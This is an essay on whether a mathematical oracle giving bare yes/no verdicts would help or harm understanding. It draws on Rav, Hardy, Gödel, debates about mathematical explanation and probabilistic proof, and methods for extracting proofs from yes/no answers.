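# Would an oracle that answers mathematical questions with a bare yes or no help or harm understanding?

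## The thought experiment of an oracle for mathematics

An oracle for mathematics is an imagined device that instantly and correctly answers any precisely stated yes/no question about mathematics, and gives nothing besides the answer. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no computer program could do this. Philosophers and mathematicians discuss the device because it separates knowing that a statement is true from having a proof of it, which normally come together. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav named it PYTHIAGORA, after Pythagoras and the Pythia, the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Rav thought it would ruin mathematics. Others answer that it would spare people years of effort on false statements and leave them free to look for reasons.

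### From a pattern to a formal proof

One small example illustrates most of the vocabulary of the dispute. Hanna and Barbeau use it in *Proof in Mathematics* to introduce the need for proof. Adding up the odd numbers in order gives squares: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². The pattern continues in further cases, and most people would soon bet that it holds for the first billion odd numbers. Natural scientists accept general facts on evidence of this kind. A mathematician with only this evidence calls it a conjecture that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody thinks may be true and nobody has yet proved or refuted.

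An informal proof is an argument as mathematicians write it, in ordinary language and symbols, meant to convince and inform other experts. For example, an informal proof can show that adding up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square. A square with n rows of n dots grows into the next larger square when we add a row of n dots along the bottom, a column of n dots down the side and one dot in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 new dots, which is the next odd number. Starting from a single dot, each odd number in turn therefore adds one layer to the square, so the running total is always a square. Anyone who follows this knows that the claim holds and also has a fair idea why.

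A formal proof of the same claim is a finite string of symbols in which each step follows from axioms by fixed rules. It replaces the dots with a definition of the sum, checks the case n = 1, and derives (n + 1)² from n² + (2n + 1), where even swapping two terms requires a rule. Few people would write or read such a proof by hand. A proof assistant such as Lean, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likens to "a tireless proofreader", is a program that checks it. The user enters high-level commands that break the goal into smaller goals, and the program verifies every step.

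Other conjectures remain open for much longer. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested in a letter to Leonhard Euler that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 = 5 + 23. After nearly three centuries of work, nobody has found an exception or a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, and Lean accepted the proof, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026).

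### Rav's machine and Hardy's remark

In the logician Ali Enayat's retelling of the thought experiment, in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), a mathematician types any properly formulated problem into a machine called PYTHIAGORA and immediately receives a verdict, the bare answer "true" or "false". The machine would settle Goldbach's conjecture in a moment. If the only purpose of proof were to find out what is true, mathematicians could spend their time thinking up conjectures and leave the machine to determine whether they are correct.

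A formalist, someone who sees mathematics as the derivation of formulas from axioms by fixed rules, ought to be delighted by PYTHIAGORA. David Hilbert, the mathematician associated with this view, wanted a single formal system for all of mathematics that was consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), complete (it always proves one of the two) and equipped with a decision procedure, a mechanical method for telling whether any assertion is a theorem. Chaitin (1993), in *Randomness in Arithmetic and The Decline and Fall of Reductionism*, doubts that Hilbert expected this method to be practical, but PYTHIAGORA would be a practical version of it.

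A common belief about ordinary proofs, which philosophers call the Standard View, suggests the same conclusion. As Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) describe it in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, an informal proof justifies a theorem because it corresponds to a formal proof that somebody could write out with enough work. If that were the whole value of an informal proof, a machine that reported whether the theorem was true would make the proof superfluous. But defenders of the Standard View can still hold that proofs have other uses.

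Rav put the other uses of proof first. He argued that mathematicians invent their methods and concepts, and discover links between theories, while looking for proofs. Theorems, on his view, are little more than labels for what the proofs contain. A machine that ended the search for proofs would therefore cut off the source of new mathematics while appearing to complete the subject.

Commentators disagree about what the story is meant to show. Weatherall and Wolfson take it as a forecast of doom. Michael de Villiers (2003), in the Hebrew essay *הוכחה*, asks whether such a machine would bring about the collapse of proof and answers with a flat no, because mathematicians often care less about whether a conjecture is true than about what they discover in trying to prove it. These readings are compatible but easy to confuse. Proofs could keep all their value in a world with PYTHIAGORA even if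 mathematicians stopped looking for them because they already had the answers. The forecast of doom therefore needs a claim about how people would behave, which an argument about the value of proofs doesn't supply by itself.

G. H. Hardy, the English number theorist, made a similar forecast seventy years before Rav. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) opens with a 1929 passage in which Hardy imagined a finite system of rules for telling whether any formula is "demonstrable or not". Such rules would solve all mathematical problems mechanically, and then "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Hardy assumed that no such rules existed and thought this very fortunate. Taken literally, his remark presupposes that a mathematician's activities consist in settling problems, which Rav rejects. In Rav's forecast, mathematicians still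 have plenty to do but lose the occasion for doing it.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved Hardy right about the rules. As the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman explains in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a program can still work through all the formal proofs of a fixed system one by one, and it will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has none, the search may run forever, and the person waiting cannot tell whether it is hopeless or just slow. Rav asked readers to pretend that PYTHIAGORA could do what no program can.

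### What exactly the device answers

Hardy wrote about what is demonstrable, and PYTHIAGORA's screen shows "true" or "false". The difference matters. Fix some axioms, for instance ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and write Γ for them. Dean and Naibo define the provable statements as the set

PROV(Γ) = { φ : Γ ⊢ φ },

where φ stands for any statement in the language of the axioms and Γ ⊢ φ means that a formal proof leads from the axioms to φ. One possible machine tells its user whether φ belongs to this set. Another tells its user whether φ is true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no one can choose the axioms so as to make the two machines agree: any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list, and that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements without a proof and without a refutation. Such a statement is independent of the axioms. The standard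 example is the statement that ZFC contains no contradiction. Most logicians believe it, and ZFC does not prove it. Asked about this statement, a provability machine answers "not provable", and it gives the same answer about the negation. A truth machine answers "true". A user of the provability machine who read "not provable" as "false" would go badly wrong.

For some conjectures, knowing what the axioms can prove is enough to know what is true. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and a finite calculation with the primes below that number confirms this. Any reasonable axioms can reproduce the calculation and so refute the conjecture. If the axioms do not refute it, then it is true, so anyone who trusts them can settle the matter by asking a provability machine a single question, "Do these axioms refute Goldbach's conjecture?" This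 method does not work for the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation would show that it is false. A provability machine could report that neither the conjecture nor its negation is provable, which would leave its truth unknown.

In general, a truth machine is far more powerful than a provability machine. Logicians rank sets of statements by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" are needed to define them. Dean and Naibo point out that the set of provable statements of ordinary arithmetic is at the first level of this ranking, while the set of true ones is above every level. A truth machine can also answer every question a provability machine can, since whether given axioms prove φ is itself a precise mathematical question with a yes-or-no answer.

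Rav's story does not make clear whether the oracle reports provability or truth. A universal decision machine, in the logicians' sense of "decision", settles provability, but PYTHIAGORA answers "true" or "false". Truth is the stronger reading, and it suits the dispute better because it gives those who welcome the oracle everything they could ask for, so any remaining harm cannot be blamed on a weakness in the device. On this reading, the oracle answers "true" or "false" even for an independent statement, provided the statement has a truth value. Almost everybody grants that statements of arithmetic do. Set theorists disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that is independent of ZFC, has one. If it has none, "is it true?" has no correct yes/no answer and the oracle does not cover that question, though it does cover "is it independent of ZFC?"

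PYTHIAGORA answers any precise yes/no question about mathematics. Computer scientists' oracles are also instant, always right and closed to inspection, but each answers only one type of question, such as whether a number is prime, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* explains. Because PYTHIAGORA has no such limit, users can also ask about proofs themselves, such as whether ZFC proves a statement in fewer than a million symbols. A patient user might learn a good deal from questions like that. Users can't ask "Why is it true?" or "Is this conjecture interesting?", because neither is a precise yes/no question.

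The oracle is infallible by definition, but its users would still need a reason to trust it. Presumably they would begin with questions whose answers they already had, and after some thousands of correct verdicts they would stop worrying. That would be strong evidence, but of the same kind as the first few sums of odd numbers, where case after case came out right. Every belief they then took from the oracle would rest on these tests. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had hoped that people in a dispute would instead say *calculemus*, "let us calculate", and *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) explains that this hope is appealing because a checked proof requires no trust. PYTHIAGORA's users have nothing to calculate. The thought experiment has to assume that they trust the oracle, because an infallible device that nobody had reason to believe would be no more useful to them than a good guesser.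 Error is a serious worry with real machines, but it is no part of Rav's complaint.

### Machines that resemble the oracle

Unlike the oracle, a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof that its user supplies. If Lean rejects the proof, the statement may still be true, and another argument may establish it. A proof that Lean accepts must first have been found by a person or a program.

A machine that prints opaque proofs is easier to mistake for an oracle. Such proofs are correct, and people can check them, perhaps only by machine, but they learn little from them about why the theorem holds. Klainerman writes of proofs of this kind, which succeed only because a machine can go through a myriad of cases. In November 2026 reports appeared that an AI system had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the primes. *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik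 gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026) reports that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for human readers, and that even its author did not yet fully understand it. Such a proof is close to a bare verdict in practice but far from one in principle, because it gave mathematicians a text to work on, whereas PYTHIAGORA would have given them only the word "true". They were racing to verify the proof when, by 20 November, a human proof emerged, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported.

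A fallible predictor, unlike the oracle, gives an opinion about a statement and is sometimes wrong. Mathematicians have always been predictors of this sort. Timothy Gowers (2023), himself a mathematician, described his colleagues as quietly confident of the Riemann hypothesis and extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture. A program that guessed right 99 times in 100 would make such opinions more reliable, but they would still be opinions, and its users would still want a proof to rule out an error. The oracle is never wrong, so it removes that reason for wanting a proof. Programs that search for proofs with limited resources differ from the oracle in another way, since they sometimes return nothing. According to *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, researchers score them by the share of test statements they prove in a fixed number of attempts. A failed attempt doesn't settle whether the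 statement is true.

So the oracle's user becomes certain about one statement at a time, but has no text to study. What do mathematicians gain from knowing whether a statement is true before there is a proof? And what would they lose, or stop doing, if they could get an answer about any statement just by asking?

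## Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Mathematicians use the word "understanding" for several things. A student can understand why a theorem holds, see the idea behind one particular proof of it, or understand a whole subject such as geometry well enough to work in it. All of these differ from knowing that a theorem is true. Avigad (2026) relates in *Mathematical Understanding* that the geometer William Thurston noticed that people new to computers might print out a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want it, because they had wanted understanding rather than answers.

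### Two proofs and a verdict

D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* compares two proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n². One uses mathematical induction, which shows that a claim holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for some number, it also holds for the next. Here the first case is 1 = 1², and the step is n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

The other proof uses a square of dots, to which each odd number in turn adds one L-shaped layer. Conversely, a finished square with n rows of n dots can be divided into n nested L-shapes, one for each of the first n odd numbers.

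Both arguments are sound, but D'Alessandro thinks the induction leaves the result unexplained, because rearranging symbols into the right form gives no clue why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares. The L-shapes give that clue, and they also lead to the formula, whereas anyone who sets out to prove it by induction must already have guessed n². They also suggest peeling a cube of blocks in the same way. The layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so these numbers should add up to cubes, and they do: 1 + 7 = 8 and 1 + 7 + 19 = 27.

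Someone who asks the oracle whether the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and is told yes, can safely say that the first thousand odd numbers add up to a million. That knowledge is useful, but the user had to supply the formula, and the oracle's answer doesn't help them find the next one.

The philosopher James Robert Brown, however, suspects that the proof by induction explains more than the picture does, because the step from n to n + 1 best characterizes the natural numbers. Part of the difference between the proofs also lies in the reader, since someone who notices that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² is the L-shape written in symbols may well get from the induction everything that the picture offers.

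### Whether a verdict gives knowledge

Some would say that a mathematician who has only the oracle's answer doesn't even know that the theorem is true. Journal editors want proofs, and mathematicians often say that nobody knows a claim until somebody has proved it. Philosophers have examined this attitude using the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, a real procedure that returns something like the oracle's answer.

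The test is based on Pierre de Fermat's discovery that if n is prime and a is any smaller positive whole number, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves remainder 4 on division by 15. So 15 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The calculation proves this without revealing the factors 3 and 5. The number 2 is called a "witness" that 15 is composite. Fermat's version is unreliable for certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. Gary Miller found a stricter condition, and Michael Rabin proved that under this condition at least three quarters of the numbers below any composite n are witnesses, as Easwaran (2009) explains in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*.

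The Miller–Rabin test picks k numbers below n at random and tries each one. If any of them is a witness, n is certainly composite. If none is, the test declares n prime, and this can be wrong. A composite number survives one round with a chance of at most 1/4 and k rounds with a chance of at most 1/4ᵏ, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion. The chance that a number is composite after passing is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the number was to be prime beforehand. By Bayes' theorem,

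P(composite | passed) ≤ (1/4ᵏ) × P(composite) / P(prime).

Someone might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against n being prime. After twenty rounds without a witness, they would put the chance that n is composite below one in a billion.

Mathematicians use such numbers in encryption, but they won't put one on the list of largest known primes until somebody has a deductive proof. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for an epistemic reason for this, meaning one to do with finding the truth or understanding it. Reliability isn't one. Dividing n by every whole number from 2 up to √n can prove that n is prime, but for a large n this takes so many divisions that a slip can be more likely than an error in the Miller–Rabin test. Mistakes in deductive proofs aren't always easy to find, either. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's supposed proof of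 the four-colour theorem, whereas anyone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can run the test again with new random numbers.

A probabilistic primality test gives hardly any insight into why a number is prime, but that doesn't explain why mathematicians reject its evidence, because trial division gives hardly any either and still counts as a proof. Mathematicians value understanding, but they don't require it of every proof. Fallis found other aims that would account for their practice, such as never being wrong through bad luck alone, but he could not see why anyone should care so much about those. He concluded that there may be no good epistemic reason for rejecting probabilistic evidence.

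Easwaran proposed that a proof should be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. Suppose an author publishes a hundred numbers, with calculations showing that none of them is a witness that n is composite. A reader can check every calculation and still have no good reason to think n is prime, because up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may fail to be witnesses, and the author could have picked the hundred from among them. An author who chose the numbers at random knows this, but the reader has to take the author's word for it. Using a fixed public list, such as numbers taken from the digits of π, would not always solve this problem, because an author could sometimes search for a composite n with no witnesses on the list. Easwaran describes transferability as a social virtue. A solitary mathematician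 doesn't need it, but it lets a community inspect all its arguments without granting anyone special authority.

Jackson replied in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009) that random tests do transfer on any suitable definition. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011) that the aims transferability serves don't explain a complete ban. Readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran had already considered this and answered that such readers produce new evidence instead of receiving the author's proof. That describes the situation well, but it is a weak reason to deny that they know n is prime. Easwaran doesn't deny it, and he allows that arguments that don't transfer may also give knowledge. He leaves open whether mathematicians ought to insist on transferability.

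PYTHIAGORA's verdicts fail Easwaran's condition because they have no steps to consider. Anyone who doubts a verdict can reproduce it by asking the question again, and in that respect the verdicts are more like measurements than proofs. Rabin's theorem limits how often the Miller–Rabin test can be wrong, whereas the oracle's users have only its record of correct answers. But once that record is long enough to justify their trust, it is hard to see why they would not know what the oracle tells them, just as most people know the distance to the moon, so if a verdict lacks something important, it is probably something other than knowledge.

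### What understanding consists in

Avigad identifies understanding with abilities. A teacher asked to explain what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems they can apply correctly. Similarly, understanding a proof includes being able to discover it and others like it.

One of Avigad's examples is a fact that Diophantus noticed about sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are such sums, and so is their product, in two ways: 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². The product of two such sums is always another, and school algebra proves it:

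(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anybody can multiply this out, but doing so doesn't reveal where the right-hand side came from.

A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b², which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Changing the sign of i throughout a correct calculation leaves it correct, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which proves the theorem. The proof also explains the formula, because (a + bi)(c + di) equals (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. Changing the sign of d then gives the other way of writing 65. A reader can also replace i with √−2, and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² has that form too, as in 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

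Researchers in mathematics education often treat abilities as outward signs of understanding. On this view, a student may carry out a calculation perfectly but lack the conceptual grasp needed to adapt it to a new setting, and a theory of understanding should describe that grasp. Avigad replies that a detailed enough account of abilities already describes it, provided the account includes how abilities depend on one another, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits.

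The oracle makes the objection harder to dismiss. Its owner can settle any yes/no question in mathematics, which sounds like a great mathematical ability, but may understand nothing. Avigad can reply that he means the ability to reason towards a goal, and typing in a question is not reasoning. But then nobody can judge understanding by results alone, without looking at how a person reached them.

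*Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) focuses on how a proof reaches its conclusion. It starts from Henri Poincaré's observation that people can check every step of a proof and still feel they haven't understood it, because they don't see why the steps come in that order. On Hamami and Morris's account, someone understands a proof if and only if she has rationally reconstructed its plan. The plan is a tree whose root is the intention to prove the theorem. This branches into smaller intentions until each is an intention to make a single inference.

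They illustrate this with a proof that n² + 3n is always even. The plan is to treat even n and odd n separately, then combine the cases. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2). To understand the proof, a reader must recover this tree and also work out why a sensible person would branch at each point, for instance why anyone would separate even n from odd n.

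A reader could do all this and still miss a simpler reason why the theorem is true. n² + 3n equals n(n + 3), and one of two numbers that differ by 3 is always even. Hamami and Morris can accept this, since they set out to describe what it is to understand a proof, which they think is usually a precondition for understanding why a theorem holds. But the restriction to proofs matters for the dispute about the oracle. A verdict has no plan, so there is trivially nothing in it to understand. Their account does not address whether a verdict could help somebody towards understanding the theorem.

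Other philosophers have tried to say directly what makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof makes essential use of a "characterizing property" of something in the theorem, roughly a property that singles it out from similar things. Philosophers disagree about what this implies for proofs by induction. Steiner held that they usually don't explain, but Brown defends them, arguing that induction captures what is characteristic of the natural numbers. D'Alessandro notes that Steiner's own theory might support Brown.

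Philip Kitcher held that an explanation unifies by deriving many facts from few patterns of argument. This fits a common complaint about proofs that go through a long list of cases. As the philosopher Mark Colyvan says, such proofs may give a different reason in each case, so that the theorem seems to hold by accident. But having few patterns is not enough. "The oracle says that P, and the oracle is always right, so P" is a single pattern that covers every statement the oracle confirms, and it explains none of them. Kitcher foresaw such difficulties and ruled out patterns so loose that any statement would fit, which excludes the oracle's. This restriction deals less easily with mechanical methods, such as Alfred Tarski's procedure for deciding statements of elementary geometry, which follow one strict pattern and often give little insight.

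Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, tried to settle whether inductive proofs explain their theorems while assuming little more than that explanations cannot be circular. Take the theorem that the first k odd numbers add up to k². Its proof by induction can start at 5 instead of 1, since 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 5². The usual inductive step proves the cases above 5. For the cases below, subtracting the k-th odd number, 2k − 1, from k² leaves (k − 1)². This proves the theorem just as well. If the ordinary induction explains the theorem, the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5, but if the induction from 5 explains it, the case n = 5 helps to explain the case n = 1. Both proofs cannot be explanations, because that would be circular. Since they differ only in their starting point, Lange concludes that neither is.

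Alan Baker objected that they differ in more than that, because the induction from 5 needs separate arguments for going up and going down, which may make it the worse explanation. Dougherty (2017), in *What inductive explanations could not be*, instead regards them as one explanation presented in two ways, in which case there is no circle. Lange concedes that anyone who thinks 1 is somehow prior to the other numbers can resist his argument. These objections leave his conclusion in doubt. The L-shape proof avoids the problem if one reads it as cutting up a finished square, because it then never uses one case to establish another.

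According to Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation*, Lange also proposes that when a theorem has a notable symmetry, an explanatory proof must use it. Avigad's example fits this well, because a² + b² stays the same when b changes sign and the proof with norms uses that symmetry. Many theorems have no striking symmetry, though, so the proposal can be only part of an account of what makes a proof explanatory.

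D'Alessandro and Lehet (2022), in *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, define explanation in terms of understanding, rather than the reverse. They say that a piece of mathematics explains if and only if it produces an appropriate kind of understanding. If readers differ in what they need to understand, this would account for the disagreement about induction. But anyone who accepts this definition can't also define understanding as having an explanation without circularity.

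### Correctness and the worth of a proof

If proofs are valuable because they give understanding, how much does their correctness contribute? Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. By their definitions, a proof is formally correct if it can be turned into a formal proof, and it has epistemic value if it is fit for the purposes that proofs serve in mathematical practice.

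They argue that a correct proof does not contribute to mathematics if its result interests nobody, or if the result is interesting but no human being can follow the proof. In their view, the aim of mathematics is to understand mathematical structures, though they decline to define "understand". Their argument seems too strong in the second case. They mention, and do not dispute, that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can have value because mathematicians use it in proving other things. An oracle's yes or no would provide that knowledge even if nobody could follow a proof.

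Weatherall and Wolfson rely largely on fruitful mistakes to argue that correctness is not necessary. Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895), which launched the field now called algebraic topology, contains many errors. One was his claim that any three-dimensional space that matches the sphere in certain algebraic measurements must be a sphere. Discovering that this was false led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work that grew out of it brought four Fields Medals, one of which was declined. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that a wrong argument justifies nothing by itself and that "proof" normally implies success. The example therefore supports a claim about the activity of proving more than one about finished proofs. They accept this and, like Rav, place the value in the activity.

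None of this refutes the Standard View as its defenders understand it, because the view concerns only what makes a proof rigorous, namely that a formal proof corresponds to it. A rigorous proof can still be dull. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls the view almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. Jody Azzouni holds that an ordinary proof indicates that a formal one exists, and argues that this explains why mathematicians widely agree on which proofs are correct. Avigad holds that to judge a proof correct is in effect to judge that a formal counterpart exists, whatever goes on in the reader's mind.

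It is puzzling how reading a few pages of informal proof could assure anyone that a formal proof exists, since formal proofs can be enormously long and a single error invalidates them. Avigad answers that readers gain their confidence by understanding the informal proof rather than checking the formal one, and that standard mathematical methods are robust against small slips. If that is right, mathematicians have wanted to understand proofs both because they like understanding and because it protects them from error. An oracle would make that protection unnecessary, so anyone who expects people to keep seeking understanding in PYTHIAGORA's world must suppose that they want it for other reasons.

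### Why mathematicians prove theorems again

Mathematicians keep proving theorems that already have accepted proofs, which is some evidence that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why. Robin Chapman, for example, collected fourteen proofs that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6.

John Dawson asked why people re-prove theorems, and the blog post *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements* discusses several of his reasons. The first proof may be convoluted, explain too little, or use ideas foreign to the theorem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof needs much heavier machinery, and Colin McLarty wants a new one because he thinks a theorem only about numbers ought to have a proof only about numbers. A correct proof may also fail to persuade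 some readers. The oracle's verdict would persuade everyone who trusted it, which would remove this last motive, but it would not make any proof clearer or rid it of foreign ideas.

People who re-prove a theorem have an earlier proof to improve on, but the oracle's users would not. D'Alessandro describes a case closer to theirs. Calculations had suggested that a certain infinite sum of fractions built from polynomials cancels to exactly zero. In 2015 an online collaboration called Polymath looked for a theoretical explanation, which David Speyer eventually supplied. D'Alessandro says the mathematicians who had noticed the cancellation already knew it was real and wanted to know why. But they had only numerical evidence and no proof, so some of them may have wanted certainty as well.

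Sometimes even a proof leaves out what people most want to know. Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can turn inside out if its surface may pass through itself but not crease. His proof did not show the process, which became clear only when Bernard Morin built clay models of the stages. Someone who asked PYTHIAGORA the question would read "true" and could rely on that in other arguments, but would have neither Smale's method nor Morin's models. To understand more, they would have to work it out themselves or ask the oracle another question.

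## How much can be learned from yes/no questions alone

A single yes or no carries very little information, but PYTHIAGORA's users can ask as many precise questions as they like. They can't ask why a theorem is true, but they can recover a full proof by asking whether there is one that begins with a certain symbol, then asking about the second symbol, and so on to the end.

### Building a solution from yes/no answers

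Computer scientists call the method search-to-decision reduction, because it replaces a search for something by a series of decisions about whether such a thing exists. Their standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and a solution is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. Take

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃).

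Suppose the oracle has confirmed that this formula has a solution. The user asks whether x₁ can be true. The oracle answers yes, so the user sets x₁ to true. The user then asks whether x₂ can be false with x₁ true. The oracle answers no, so x₂ must be true. The oracle also answers no when asked whether x₃ can be false with x₁ and x₂ true, so x₃ must be true as well. Anyone can confirm this solution by checking the three brackets. A formula with 100 variables takes 101 questions, including the first one about whether a solution exists, whereas trying combinations one by one could take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰.

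The check at the end also removes the need to trust a "yes" from the oracle. If the values work, the formula has a solution, even if the oracle is unreliable. The user cannot catch a false "no" this way, because it leaves no values to try.

How much a user can learn from an oracle depends on the questions it accepts. An oracle that only answers "Is this number prime?" would say that 8,051 is not, without revealing its factors. One that answers "Does this number have a factor between a and b?" would let the user find them. The smallest factor of 8,051 above 1 is at most 89, because 90² is greater than 8,051. The user first asks about 2 to 45, then repeatedly asks about half of the remaining range, and finds 83 after at most seven questions. Dividing 8,051 by 83 gives the other factor, 97.

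### Extracting a proof bit by bit

The same method can find the length of a theorem's shortest proof. A computer stores a formal proof as a string of bits, so whether ZFC proves a given theorem in at most N bits is a precise question. The user first asks whether ZFC proves the theorem at all, because otherwise the next step might never end. The user then asks whether there is a proof of at most 2 bits, 4 bits, 8 bits, and so on, until the answer is yes. Each further question halves the remaining range until only one length is left. If the shortest proof has a million bits, this takes about forty questions.

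After that, the user needs one question for each bit of the proof. The user first asks whether there is a proof of exactly this length that begins with 0, and writes down 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The next question is whether there is a proof of this length that begins with that bit followed by 0. After a million such questions, the user has a complete proof, roughly fifty pages of text, and can run it through a proof checker.

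A person who typed one question a minute for eight hours every day would need almost six years to ask a million questions, while a computer that sent a million questions a second would need one second. Even at that speed, getting a 200-terabyte proof from the oracle, like the one a computer produced in 2016, would take about 50 years, because the proof contains 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits and each answer gives at most one bit.

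Quoting all the bits found so far also makes each question longer than the last. It would be better to ask, "In the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, is bit number 5,000 a 1?" Such questions are independent, so several people could share the work, or one person could start reading in the middle. Reducing the number of questions is harder. Ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so nobody can reliably recover a million arbitrary bits with fewer than a million questions. But a 200-terabyte proof from a computer isn't arbitrary, because a far shorter program produced it. The user could instead extract that program, with a limit on its running time, and run it to print the proof.

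Some true statements have no proof in ZFC for the user to extract. If the oracle confirms that a statement is one of these, the user can only ask about stronger axioms. Other statements have proofs too long for anyone to write down. Dean and Naibo mention Rohit Parikh's result that some statements have only astronomically long proofs from the given axioms, although the same axioms yield a short proof that the statement is provable. The user could avoid trying to extract such a proof by first asking the oracle one question about its length.

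To close the loophole, the oracle's designer would have to refuse questions about equations as well as questions about proofs, which would probably ruin the device. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method of telling whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Dean and Naibo list it among the problems that a decision method for provability would solve. A method for solving Hilbert's problem would also decide provability, because for any statement, a logician can construct an equation that has a solution exactly when the axioms prove the statement. A user who could not ask whether a statement is provable could ask whether its equation has a solution instead.

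PYTHIAGORA therefore differs from a machine that prints proofs mainly in how much work its users must do. This weakens Rav's contrast between having verdicts and having proofs, but it doesn't refute his forecast, because people might not bother to extract proofs, or might get little from them. The method returns the shortest string that passes the checker, which may well be an opaque proof. A user can ask for a proof that relies only on certain lemmas, but can't ask for a clear one until somebody has defined "clear" precisely.

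### Varying the question

A user can also learn something about the reasons for a theorem without extracting a proof. One example is the theorem that if n is a prime greater than 3, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 (7² − 1 = 48, for instance). The user can drop or weaken one condition at a time, and change the constant, and ask whether the statement is still true.

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
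| n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime n greater than 3 | true |
| The same holds with some number larger than 24 | false |
| n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime n | false |
| n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every odd n | false |
| n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every n that is not a multiple of 3 | false |
| n² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every odd n that is not a multiple of 3 | true |
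| n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n | true |
| n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 for every n that is not a multiple of 3 | true |

The theorem holds for any whole number n that is not divisible by 2 or 3, whether or not n is prime. The words "greater than 3" are there to exclude the primes 2 and 3. The theorem also splits into two parts, because 24 = 8 × 3. The number n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 because n is odd, and it is a multiple of 3 because n is not a multiple of 3. Someone who knows this can tell that 35² − 1 is a multiple of 24, although 35 is not prime and the original theorem doesn't cover it.

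The user still doesn't know why n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 when n is odd. It factors as (n − 1)(n + 1). If n is odd, these factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the product is a multiple of 8. If n is not a multiple of 3, one of the factors is, so the product is too. The factorisation isn't in the table, so the user has to think of it or extract a proof that uses it.

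If understanding consists in abilities, as Avigad holds, the user has gained some from the eight verdicts. They are a fair substitute for the first half of an explanation, which identifies which conditions matter and what each contributes. Scientists come to understand nature in a similar way when they change one condition of an experiment at a time. But much of what the user gained here depended on the choice of questions. Whoever asked about odd numbers already suspected that primality was a distraction, and a user without such suspicions could collect thousands of verdicts and have only a long list of facts.

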